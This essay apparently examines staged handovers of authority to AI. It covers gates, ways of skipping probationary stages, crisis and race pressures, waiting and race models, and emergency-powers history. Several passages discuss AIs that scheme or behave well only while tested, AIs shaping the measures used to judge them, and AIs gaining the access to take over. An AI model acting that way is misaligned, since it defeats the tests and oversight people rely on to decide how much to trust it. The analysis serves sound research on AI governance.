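# Crisis and race pressure to skip stages when authority is handed to AI

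## What a staged handover is and how a stage gets skipped

A staged handover is a transfer of decision authority to an artificial intelligence (AI) system in steps, where each step depends on the system's record at the previous one. People already give one another responsibility this way. New employees serve a probationary period, and in many countries learners drive with a supervisor for months before driving alone. An AI might advise a ministry in the first step and, some years later, issue orders that no official reads beforehand in the last.

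A staged handover gives an AI system authority in steps, called stages. A gate is the test or decision that the system has to pass between one stage and the next before it gets wider authority. It can be a measured standard, an auditor's report, a vote, or some mixture. In a probationary stage, the system holds limited authority under review before it is given more. Skipping a stage means giving the system wider authority without the time, evidence or approval that its schedule required. No government has yet run such a schedule to its end, so evidence about how one would fare in a war or a blackout has to come from formal models, experiments, and the history of other rules that governments dropped in a hurry.

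Take an invented case. A country adopts an AI system to allocate electric power and emergency supplies such as fuel, drinking water and medicines. A statute lays down four stages of at least twelve months each:

| Stage | What the system does | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advises on who should get what | Make every decision themselves |
| 2 | Acts after approval | Sign each plan before it takes effect |
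| 3 | Acts unless an official vetoes | Have a few hours to stop a plan |
| 4 | Acts alone | Review the results afterwards |

Before each promotion, an independent board compares the system's record with a standard in the statute, and parliament then votes. The system needs at least three years before it can act alone. Everything about this country is made up, including the twelve-month figure, whose only justification is that it covers each season once.

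The advisory stage has a counterpart in American courtrooms. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, provided they also received warnings about its limitations. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reads the ruling as allowing the program to inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost argues that judges can maintain this distinction because the program is not much better than they are, if at all, and they can still form their own view. He considers it an open question whether anyone could do so with a far more capable adviser.

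### What a probationary stage is for

The obvious purpose of a stage is to gather evidence. A year of advice on power allocation covers a winter peak, a summer heatwave and probably a storm or two, and the board can compare what the system recommended with what happened. Rost draws on Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority, under which an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already had reason to do. On that view, the record matters because people need to be able to judge the authority's results, even if they do not understand how it reasons.

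That gets harder as the system's powers grow, and Rost gives two reasons. A very capable system changes the world it acts in, so nobody can say with confidence what would have happened without it. It can also anticipate and shape the measures people will use to judge it. Suppose that in the invented country, the system has spent a year at stage 3 rerouting the grid and moving fuel depots, and blackouts have fallen by a third. The government cannot say with confidence whether its officials would have done as well with the new depots, because there is no longer a parallel set of human decisions to compare. Stage 1 allowed that comparison because officials were still deciding everything themselves, so it provides the cleanest evidence even though it is the dullest stage. A government that skips it cannot easily collect the same evidence later.

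A probationary stage also keeps the handover easy to reverse. A ministry that switches off an AI adviser loses some convenience. Switching off a system that has run the grid alone for five years could be far more disruptive, because the human dispatchers have retired and their control room has been turned into offices. In *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, Cleo Nardo (2026) thinks it likely enough that AIs given decision-making power will later hand it back that people should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. This advice applies even more strongly to a staged handover, which assumes that the system might fail its next test.

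The remaining purpose of the stages is to give people time to adapt. Courts have to work out who is liable for a bad allocation, and hospitals have to learn how to appeal against one. Nobody knows how much time this needs, but some proposals allow a lot. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a plan by a group of AI safety writers for reaching very advanced AI slowly, one of them described a very long period in which AIs stay at roughly human level and many people work with them for years before any handover.

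An AI can be at different stages for different tasks. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a spectrum from treating an AI as a likely saboteur to relying on it for everything, and allows for deference task by task. The allocation system could be at stage 3 for fuel deliveries and stage 1 for hospital power. This is sensible engineering, but it adds gates that someone has to enforce.

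### Who is proposing this, and who objects

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (June 2026), written during a stay at the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason about ethics and revise their values as they learn. The essay sets six conditions that AIs should meet first. They should be free of hidden schemes, good at philosophy, unwilling to lock in their present values, coherent in their preferences, intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and "tested". The testing condition outlines a staged handover. Before AIs take on big-picture planning, they should have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company. Before they take on everything, there should be a period in which people make the high-stakes decisions mostly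 in consultation with AI. The essay is mainly about whether to hand over, not when, and it doesn't specify how long either period should last or who should judge the results, both of which a government would be arguing about in an emergency.

The subject reached the general press that November. Teslo (2026) reported in *Handing over humanity* that many people building AI in San Francisco regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, a view its critics call "handoverism". Two weeks later, on 25 November, Mills (2026) relied on unnamed sources in an Axios report, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. Mills described a common view inside Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Executives at other companies had been speaking against the idea. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote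 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Anthropic told Axios that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He wrote that turning over governance to AI was "a bad idea" for the same reason autocracy is, because efficiency does not justify giving up self-determination, even if it led to better decisions. He distinguished this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, on which he called his view mixed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* pointed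 out that he did not address his own earlier remarks, including one from February in which he favoured leaving decisions to AI where lives and safety depend on them. The two positions are compatible if such cases count as tasks, but a staged handover can begin with tasks and end with governance. The invented system, for example, plans fuel convoys, which is a task, but it also decides which district loses power tonight, which looks a good deal like governing. The argument continued on 4 December, when Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, called the Axios framing uncharitable but added that most AI companies have no better plan than handover and know it.

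### Formal authority and real reliance

The four stages in the invented statute describe who may formally do what, but real reliance on an AI can go well beyond what they allow. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Daniel Kokotajlo, March 2026) distinguishes two kinds of reliance that people tend to confuse. It takes its larger examples from *AI 2027*, a widely read fictional scenario about the arrival of superintelligence that Kokotajlo co-wrote.

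Trust-handoff is the point at which people rely on an AI not to do decisive harm that it could do if it chose. A programmer who lets Claude write most of a codebase has made a small trust-handoff, since Claude could have planted a security hole without the programmer noticing. In the scenario, the large one comes in September 2027, when an AI that helps run its own network security gets the job of designing its successor. Decision-handoff is the point at which AIs make the decisions in practice, whoever formally signs them. The same programmer makes a small one by accepting every suggestion that isn't clearly absurd. The large one comes in July 2028, when a human committee still has formal command but its members have stopped objecting to the AI, because each time they objected it patiently explained their error and convinced them. Kokotajlo compares them to a child king with a trusted vizier.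 The king's word is law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier.

On paper, decision-handoff in the invented country comes at stage 3 or 4. In practice it could come at stage 2, if each official has four hundred plans to sign in a morning. Trust-handoff could come even earlier, once the system is connected to the switches and its plans are too complicated for anyone to spot a malicious one. Even stage 1 is not obviously safe. One reader of the post asked about a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI's briefings. Kokotajlo guesses, without much confidence, that powerful people will hand off trust too early and decisions too late. If he is right about trust, a government could keep to every date in its schedule and still hand over trust early on, even though that was what it most wanted to protect.

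A commenter who posts as Onni objected that both concepts are slippery, since the post calls them spectra but treats them as events that happen at a particular time. Onni pointed out that a company's employees could ruin it if they all acted together, yet nobody would say the shareholders had handed off trust to them at some particular moment. Nobody is likely to make a decision that feels at the time like handing off trust, either. Unless there is a line that separates handoff from no handoff, a forecast of when it will happen cannot turn out wrong. Onni would rather ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks are, and how concentrated power is in one AI instead of several competing ones. Kokotajlo replied that he was now somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms and would like them to be easier to measure.

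The objection matters for a schedule because a gate needs a date and something that people can observe. A parliament could require the board to publish how often officials change a plan, how long they spend on one, and whether the staff could still run the grid for a week by themselves, but it could not usefully forbid a system to "pass decision-handoff before 2030". Formal steps are easier to date. Bentham's Bulldog argues that even a slow and scattered handover will include some discrete decisions, such as giving AIs control over the legal system. That seems right about legal authority, but reliance on AIs may not grow on the same days.

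### Five ways to skip

The most direct way to skip a stage is to shorten it. Suppose that in the fifth month of stage 2 a drought empties the reservoirs behind the hydroelectric dams, and parliament cuts the stage's minimum length from twelve months to five. The system then enters stage 3 with a good record that doesn't cover a winter.

A board can also skip a stage without changing the schedule, by lowering the standard for passing it. Suppose the statute allows ten wrongful power cuts to hospitals and waterworks in a year, and the system causes fourteen. The board decides that cuts of under half an hour should not count, the total drops to eight, and the system passes. Outsiders will find this hard to judge, because tests do contain mistakes and the half-hour rule may be a reasonable correction, but it should worry them that the board made the rule after seeing the score.

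A waiver keeps the required time and standard in force but excuses the system from them once. For example, after an earthquake the energy minister signs an order that, for ninety days, lets the system act unless an official vetoes the action, although the system has not finished stage 2. Any other system would still have to pass the full gate. The waiver's effect depends largely on what the minister does when the order expires.

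Starting a system at a later stage skips the earlier ones, though it may not look like a skip. A neighbouring province might buy the same system and install it at stage 3 on the first day because it has already been in use for two years elsewhere. The province has a different grid and officials who have never worked with the system, so part of the record does not carry over. With software, a skip can also happen when the supplier replaces the model with a new one under the same product name and the new model is kept at the old one's stage. If the supplier does this every few months, no model completes a full twelve-month probation, though the product appears to have completed several.

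Finally, approval can become a formality while the stage officially remains in place. If an official at stage 2 still signs every plan but has stopped reading them, the system is already at stage 4 by Kokotajlo's test, which is based on whose mind an outsider should study. This can happen without anyone deciding it. Each of the other four ways involves a choice that a journalist or a court can trace through an amended statute, a revised standard, an order or a contract. Here an auditor finds a complete set of signatures. When the board meets to consider promotion, it will see that officials approved nearly everything for twelve months, and it may mistake this for independent agreement.

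### Three pressures

Crisis pressure is the push to skip a stage because an emergency makes waiting dangerous. One argument for AI authority is speed. Bentham's Bulldog expects that during very rapid technological change, some threats will require decisions faster than any human can make them. Anyone who accepts this can use it to argue against stage 2 on the night of the earthquake, when each signature delays a convoy. In the same essay, Bentham's Bulldog calls for a testing period but does not settle whether speed or testing should take priority if the threat arrives halfway through the test.

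Race pressure is the push to skip a stage because a rival may gain an advantage by not waiting. Mills reports Amodei's February 2026 argument that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first. (In his November post he noted that Anthropic had refused to let its existing models be used for that purpose.) The rival need not be an enemy. In the invented country, it may be enough that a neighbour's grid has reached stage 4, offers cheaper power, and is drawing factories across the border. Race and crisis can also occur together. Kokotajlo asks why anybody would put AIs in a position to take over, and one of his answers is an arms race on the brink of a world war, in which the people in charge conclude that the AIs will handle it better than they can.

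Performance pressure is the push to skip stages because the AI visibly outperforms the people supervising it. Mills reports that Amodei and others think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once an AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, and that proponents draw an analogy with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if statistics show the cars are safer. Rost expects this pressure never to let up, because there will always be one more task to give a system that outperforms every human institution at every task. He also gives the standard reply, from the philosopher David Estlund, that knowing better than others does not by itself confer a right to rule them. That reply may not be much help to an official in a crisis, such as an energy minister who has to explain a blackout.

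Unlike crisis and race pressure, performance pressure comes from the probation itself, when the probation goes well. Droughts and rivals arise outside the schedule, and with luck a country might get through three years without either. But after eleven good months, the twelfth looks like a waste, and a supervisor whom the system has corrected forty times will be slower to object the next time, as in Kokotajlo's story of the committee. Performance pressure therefore probably works mainly through approvals that become formalities. A crisis should tend to produce waivers, because people have to act within hours. A race runs for years, so legislatures have time to shorten stages or start late. These pairings are guesses from the logic of each situation, and real cases will mix them.

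Skipping a stage is not always a mistake. The twelve months were arbitrary, and some writers argue that an early handover can be safer when the alternatives are bad enough. Whether to wait another month depends on what would be lost by waiting, what people would learn in that time, and how much harm an untested system could do if they gave it more authority now.

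## Models of when to wait and when rivals cut safety

A short formula can combine the losses from waiting, the evidence gained by waiting, and the harm an untested system could do. The formula below does not come from a published paper, and its numbers are invented, like the country with the power grid. It is useful mainly because people who disagree about skipping a stage often disagree about only one of these quantities.

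Suppose there is a chance p that an AI is unfit for wider authority, and that promoting an unfit AI would do harm H. During a trial, an unfit AI gives itself away at a monthly rate λ (the Greek letter lambda). The chance that it has escaped detection after T months is then e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. An AI that fails the trial gets no promotion. Each month of waiting costs w, which stands for the blackouts and late convoys that a fit AI with more authority would have prevented. The expected loss from a trial of T months is

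pHe^(−λT) + wT

The expected harm falls as the trial goes on, quickly at first and then more slowly, while the cost of waiting rises at a steady rate. Another month is worth having as long as it removes more expected harm than it costs. The gain and the cost are equal when λpHe^(−λT) = w, which gives the best length for the trial:

T* = (1/λ) ln(λpH/w)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If λpH is no bigger than w, even the first month does more harm than good, so T* is zero.

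### One government, no rival

Let p be 0.1, H be 1,000 and λ be 0.1, so that each month of the trial catches roughly a tenth of the unfit systems not yet caught. The table shows how the best trial changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | p | H | w | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2 | About 16 months |
| Crisis | 0.1 | 1,000 | 6 | About 5 months |
| Severe crisis | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 or more | None |
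| Brilliant early results | 0.02 | 1,000 | 2 | None |
| Severe crisis with higher stakes | 0.1 | 10,000 | 20 | About 16 months |

On these figures, a parliament that cuts a stage to five months because of a drought could be acting sensibly, since five months is about right if the drought has tripled the harm from waiting. Changing a plan for this reason differs from what economists call time inconsistency, which is abandoning a plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

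But the formula assumes that w stays at 6 permanently, and droughts end. Suppose this one starts in month five and lasts two months. Promoting the system at once leaves an expected harm of about 61. Waiting out the drought and then finishing the sixteen-month trial adds a further loss of about 30 from waiting and leaves an expected harm of 20, for a total of 50. Immediate promotion becomes the better choice only if the drought lasts more than four and a half months, so even a severe emergency is a poor reason for a permanent promotion if it is short.

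Crises can also raise H. A bad decision by a system that allocates fuel can do more damage during a war than in peacetime. T* depends on the ratio of H to w, so if both rise tenfold, the best trial length does not change. A minister who says that every day counts is right that waiting does more harm in a crisis, but may be overlooking the rise in H.

Performance pressure acts on p, the chance that the system is unfit. If brilliant results persuade the board that p is 2 percent rather than 10, the best trial length is zero, even in calm conditions. But with λ at 0.1, three months without a fault lower an initial 10 percent only to about 7.6. Getting down to 2 percent takes about seventeen months without a fault, slightly longer than the trial itself. A board that arrives at 2 percent in the third month must be relying on other evidence, probably that the system is very good at its job. That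 is weak evidence of what the system would do once nobody could veto it.

### When the trial cannot find the fault

The formula is easiest to misread when λ is close to zero, as it is for an AI that behaves well only while people are testing it. Such an AI will pass a trial of almost any length. If λ is 0.01 and everything else is as in the calm case, T* is zero. This means that the trial is useless, not that the system is safe to promote. The expected harm from promotion is still 100, the same as without a trial.

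The government then has to compare promotion with never promoting the system, an option the formula leaves out. Refusing loses w for every month in which the system would have been useful. At 2 a month, that is 240 over ten years, so promotion has the lower expected loss. But if H is 10,000, the expected harm from promotion is 1,000, and refusing is far better. The government could also pay for a better test. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 in the calm case cuts the expected loss from 100 to about 52, so a test of that quality would be worth about 48.

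The best trial is therefore longest when the test is mediocre, because an excellent test finishes quickly and a hopeless one is not worth running. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, found the same pattern in a more elaborate model, where waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, while intermediate rates favour the longest delays. But if the starting risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

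Bostrom's delays are mostly short, typically a few years, because he treats waiting as very harmful. He counts only the interests of people alive now, some 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. On those figures, launching at once extends life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work, and including them could change the answer a great deal. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In a staged handover, most of the waiting would then come at the last gates.

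Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that no one has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, so no one knows how fast waiting makes AI safer. He considers a regulator who promises both to keep monthly risk under a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months. In his illustrative scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has 30 months in all. Meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months if all computing power goes to safety research. If that research is half as productive as he assumes, the minimum is over 34 months and the regulator must break one of the promises. A schedule with fixed dates carries a similar risk, because whoever sets the dates has to guess how much each stage will teach them before anyone has been through one.

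### The case for handing over early

In 2026, some AI safety researchers argued that handing authority to AI early could be the cautious choice. One writer condensed the argument into a diagram about a well-meaning AI company, rather than a government. The company leads its competitors by one to twelve months, and its AIs look capable and have shown no serious misalignment in behavioural tests.

The argument assumes that a company has a dangerous rival close behind it, for example one that is three months from building an AI that can improve its own software at an accelerating rate. The company has to prepare for this, which involves hard research and strategy as well as engineering.

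This work is also far more than people can do in time. If it would take human researchers between 25 and 125 years, finishing in three months means working 100 to 500 times faster. AIs might manage that, because they could think perhaps fifty times faster than people, work around the clock, and run as a hundred thousand copies, compared with the company's thousand staff. But they would also need to reason about open-ended problems roughly as well as good human thinkers.

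People cannot check all this work without losing most of the speed, because understanding new research is nearly as hard as doing it. Better oversight methods might allow a tenfold speed-up, but not a hundredfold one. So the company should let the AIs proceed without waiting for approval.

If nobody is checking the AIs, it is very important that they are not scheming, meaning secretly working towards their own goals. The argument therefore favours handing over to relatively weak AIs, which are less likely to scheme and worse at it. On the same argument, a company that waits too long needs stronger AIs to finish the work in the time left, and training them uses up still more of that time. In the waiting formula, w is enormous and p grows during the delay.

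A lot depends on how much work is needed, and the figure of 25 to 125 years is a guess. At ten times human speed, three months of supervised work would equal two and a half years of human effort. If that were enough, the company could keep its checks.

The writer who summarized the argument raised several objections to it. The company might be unreasonable and race as fast as it can whatever the risk. A disaster in the first month is worse than one in the sixth, because it leaves no time for governments to reach an agreement or for the rival to suffer a setback. Larger models could scheme less. People inside the company or the government might use the AIs to seize power for themselves. More fundamentally, the conclusion depends on many uncertain claims all being true, and simple rules, such as not doing anything likely to directly cause a catastrophe, may be a better guide. The writer still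 thought the underlying arguments were broadly correct.

Those arguments draw heavily on Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He thinks that if a developer is in a rush and cannot get more time, deferring fully to AIs is probably its best strategy, though he says this poses "huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be much better. Given a good start, he puts the chance that the AIs then manage the risks at perhaps over 90 percent, even with a lead of only about a month. That estimate leaves out much of the difficulty, because Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have already dealt separately with scheming and with AIs that behave differently when they know they are being tested. This amounts to assuming that λ is not close to zero. He also wants the AIs to accept correction and people to keep long-run decisions, such as how to govern the Earth, so his argument does not by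 itself support handing a government to an AI.

In the comments on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo discussed when to hand off trust. Kokotajlo had written that, to a first approximation, people should hand off trust only to trustworthy AIs. Greenblatt replied that handing off trust could well be right while there was still a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, if the alternatives were worse. Kokotajlo answered that he had allowed for this and that they did not disagree much in substance.

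If Kokotajlo is right that powerful people will hand off trust too early and decisions too late, there could be a "worst of both worlds" period in between. AIs would run their own data centres and improve themselves, so they could take over if they wanted to. Yet problems they could solve would go unsolved until a human, by then mostly an obstacle, gave approval. He also sees a case for such a period, because an honest AI might still want different things from the people it works for, just as a trustworthy chief executive can take a charity in a direction its board dislikes.

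In the waiting formula, w comes mostly from delaying decisions and H mostly from misplaced trust. If a schedule controls only who signs the plans, a country could bear the losses from waiting every month even though the AI already has the access it needs to do serious harm.

### What a rival adds

A rival makes waiting more harmful, because the rival may get ahead. A government may also ignore the harm an unfit AI would do to people outside its borders. Either effect shortens the best trial, even though nobody has learned anything new about the AI. In the calm case, the best trial lasted sixteen months. If the rival doubles w to 4, it falls to about nine months. It also falls to about nine if w stays at 2 but the government counts only half of H because the other half falls on foreigners. If both happen, it falls to about two.

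The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same conflict among companies, where a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure the effect by modelling three AI companies as they move from AIs that can automate the engineering behind AI research to AIs that surpass top experts in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule limits how much computing power each may spend on making AI more capable, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a worked example by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so the model's own result is the size of the gap between the two cases.

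Gan then divides the gap between two causes, the prize for arriving first and each company's disregard for the danger it creates for the others. If he removes the prize first, over 90 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk disappears. The prize's share depends on which cause is removed first, and averages 65 percent over both orders, or 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent. Making companies pay for the danger they impose on others would probably help, but much of the hurry would remain as long as coming first was worth so much.

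### How the number of rivals matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such races. In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, but their safety precautions can stand for probationary stages, since a government that skips some stages also finishes the handover sooner.

Each of n teams has a level of skill drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − E, where E is the enmity between the teams. When E is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

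Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains 1/μ in its chance of winning for each unit it cuts, and each such win is worth sE more to it than a rival's win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(nE)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams each choose half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, though with five it is still 60 percent.

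Adding teams can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on μ, the range over which teams' skill varies. Suppose each team knows its own skill but not the others', and enmity is 0.5. When μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from about 56 to 72 percent. When μ is 5, the same change lowers it from 3 percent to a little over 1. Skill matters much more when μ is 5, because skipping every precaution gains a team only one point, while skill varies by five. Only weak teams are tempted to skip precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

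Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are less hopeful about competition in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks.) In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves its chance of coming first, while investing in safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, more goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

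They also find a critical market size below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above which they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account of the paper published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it takes part, so if others are racing, it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for a similar situation, in which competitive pressure pushes firms to deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss.

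Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it makes AGI more dangerous only when the number of firms is above the critical size. With fewer firms, each may spend enough of the extra on safety to make AGI less dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a race with many firms but increase it in a race with few.

The two models differ partly in what decides the winner. In the model of firms, spending on speed decides the race, so another competitor gives every firm a reason to spend less on safety. In the 2013 model with a large μ, talent mostly decides the race, and another competitor can reduce the chance that a weak and reckless team comes first. Governments choosing when to promote an AI probably resemble the firms more closely. If several governments can buy similar systems from the same few suppliers, skipping a stage is one of the easiest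 ways to get ahead.

### Close races and desperate laggards

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that whether a race between two governments is most dangerous when they are level depends on how much they hate losing and on what the trailing government can do.

In their model, two states compete for a technology that would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and may move up in each period. A state can wait or use the technology now, and it can choose a weaker version than its knowledge allows. A more powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but also a higher risk of a disaster that harms both states. A version below the limit of a state's knowledge is safer because the state understands it better. At level 3 there is no danger. Both states would rather lose than have a disaster,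 and enmity measures how bad losing is.

Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology has little chance of working, the laggard waits. The risk then rises if the laggard catches up, because both states start using weaker versions of the technology. If enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning with its current technology, it gambles on it at once, and the leader may take more risk in order to finish first. In this case, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

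If the model is applied to a staged handover, the most worrying neighbour would be one whose AI is usable but a stage behind, and whose government regards second place as a calamity. A neighbour with no usable system is less dangerous, and so is an ally. In the model, more enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, whereas increasing any other quantity can raise or lower it.

In the model, a safety improvement can also make the race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, using a weaker version carries a 5 percent chance of disaster on each attempt. If the chance for the most powerful available version is above about 20 percent, both states can end up avoiding that version at every stage before full mastery. If it is below about 17 percent, both use it throughout. Lowering the chance from 21 to 16 percent therefore increases the overall danger, because both states now use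 the more powerful version. Further improvements reduce the danger. When enmity is high, improvements start to help sooner because the states are already taking the risk.

A real safety improvement cannot leave the lone government in the waiting formula worse off. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the government stops testing altogether, but its expected loss still falls from about 52 to 20. It shortens the trial only because doing so is now better for everyone the formula counts. In a race, each state ignores part of the harm and also reacts to the other's haste, so a modest improvement can lead both to take risks that leave them worse off.

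When their model allowed several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues looked at the least dangerous one, so real governments could do worse. Governments could also misjudge the odds or care about things the model leaves out. Laboratory race games partly test whether players do either.

### What rivals know, and who can slow down

In the 2013 model, openness between rivals can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose there are two teams, with an enmity of 1 and μ set to 2. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If each knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If both know each other's skill as well, it is 42 percent. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts its own safety to stay ahead.

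In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite result. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and each step raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Either firm can stop for good at any time. Once the risk is high enough, each would prefer to stop if the other did too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before a definite point, because a firm at that point knows that its rival will see it stop and will then want to stop as well.

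This reasoning fails if news of a stop arrives too slowly. A firm that stops may then fall behind before its rival reacts, and in some outcomes neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The model can also include each firm's suspicion that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. With this doubt added, every outcome is a race to disaster when trust is low. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms might stop immediately or never. Faster detection can even do harm at those levels, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

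The two models differ in what rivals learn about each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are, and each team then chooses its precautions once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see whether a rival has stopped and can respond. For countries handing over authority in stages, news that a neighbour's AI has become much more capable could encourage them to skip stages, while reliable news that the neighbour is still keeping its AI at stage 2 could make it easier to wait. An inspection agreement would do better to start with each country's stage than with its AI's performance scores, although inspectors may find it hard to report one without revealing the other.

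*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that inspecting rivals' research slows the race during development but adds instability near the end, when one side might break away. Gan considers a more drastic form of openness, in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. Nobody can then get ahead, so the companies slow to the pace of the common rule. He adds that in practice publication is late and incomplete, and also reaches foreign rivals.

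The models disagree about how much one firm can achieve by slowing down alone. In UChicago Harris's account, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms follow one another in stopping completely, provided the risk is high enough, information spreads quickly and each trusts the other to be rational.

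Similarly, a government that keeps its AI on probation for the full sixteen months protects its citizens from its own system. It may also persuade the neighbour to wait, depending on whether the neighbour can see that it is waiting, believes it will continue to wait, and would prefer that both move slowly over winning a fast race.

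## What emergency powers did to limits on authority

Under the waiting formula, a two-month drought was a poor reason to promote an AI permanently. A temporary promotion looks like an obvious compromise, provided the government takes the authority back afterwards. Governments have long granted authority temporarily, though nearly always to people. About 90 percent of national constitutions provide for emergencies, according to Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt in *State of Emergency* (2024). At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments did so in the spring of 2020.

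Emergency powers let a government temporarily do things that the law normally forbids. Any such arrangement has to specify who declares the emergency, who confirms it, what it suspends and what ends it. Four well-known arrangements did this very differently.

| | Who declares | Who confirms | What it suspends | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | A consul names a dictator at the Senate's request | In practice, no one else | The equal power of the two consuls, and for a long time citizens' right of appeal | Completion of the task, or six months |
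| Germany, Article 48 (1919) | The president, with a minister's signature | No one beforehand | Up to seven basic rights, and later parliament's role in making law | The president, or a majority in parliament |
| United States, National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president | No one | Limits in particular statutes | A year without renewal, the president, or an act of Congress |
| France, law of 1955 | The cabinet | Parliament, after 12 days | The need for a judge's permission to search homes or confine people | The date parliament sets, or the cabinet |

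### Rome and Weimar

Rome normally divided command between two consuls, each of whom could block the other. When they couldn't handle a war or a riot, the Senate asked a consul to name a dictator, usually a former consul. He commanded alone, but only for a stated task and for no more than six months. In the most famous story, which may well be a legend, Cincinnatus left his farm, won a war and resigned after sixteen days.

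Romans appointed dictators often until 202 BC, and the six-month limit held well, as far as the surviving accounts can be trusted. Nobody held the office for the next 120 years. In 82 BC Sulla, who had just won a civil war, revived it through a law that made him dictator with no end date. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, rewrote much of the constitution, and then resigned voluntarily. Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, then for a year, then took a ten-year term, and early in 44 BC became dictator for life. Repeated renewals had not weakened the six-month limit before Sulla. He and Caesar both commanded armies that the Senate could not stop, so nobody could enforce a limit against them.

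Germany's Weimar constitution set no such clear limit. If public order was seriously disturbed, Article 48 let the president take whatever measures were necessary and suspend seven basic rights. He had to inform the Reichstag, the elected chamber, which could make him withdraw the measures. The article left the details to a statute, which the Reichstag never passed.

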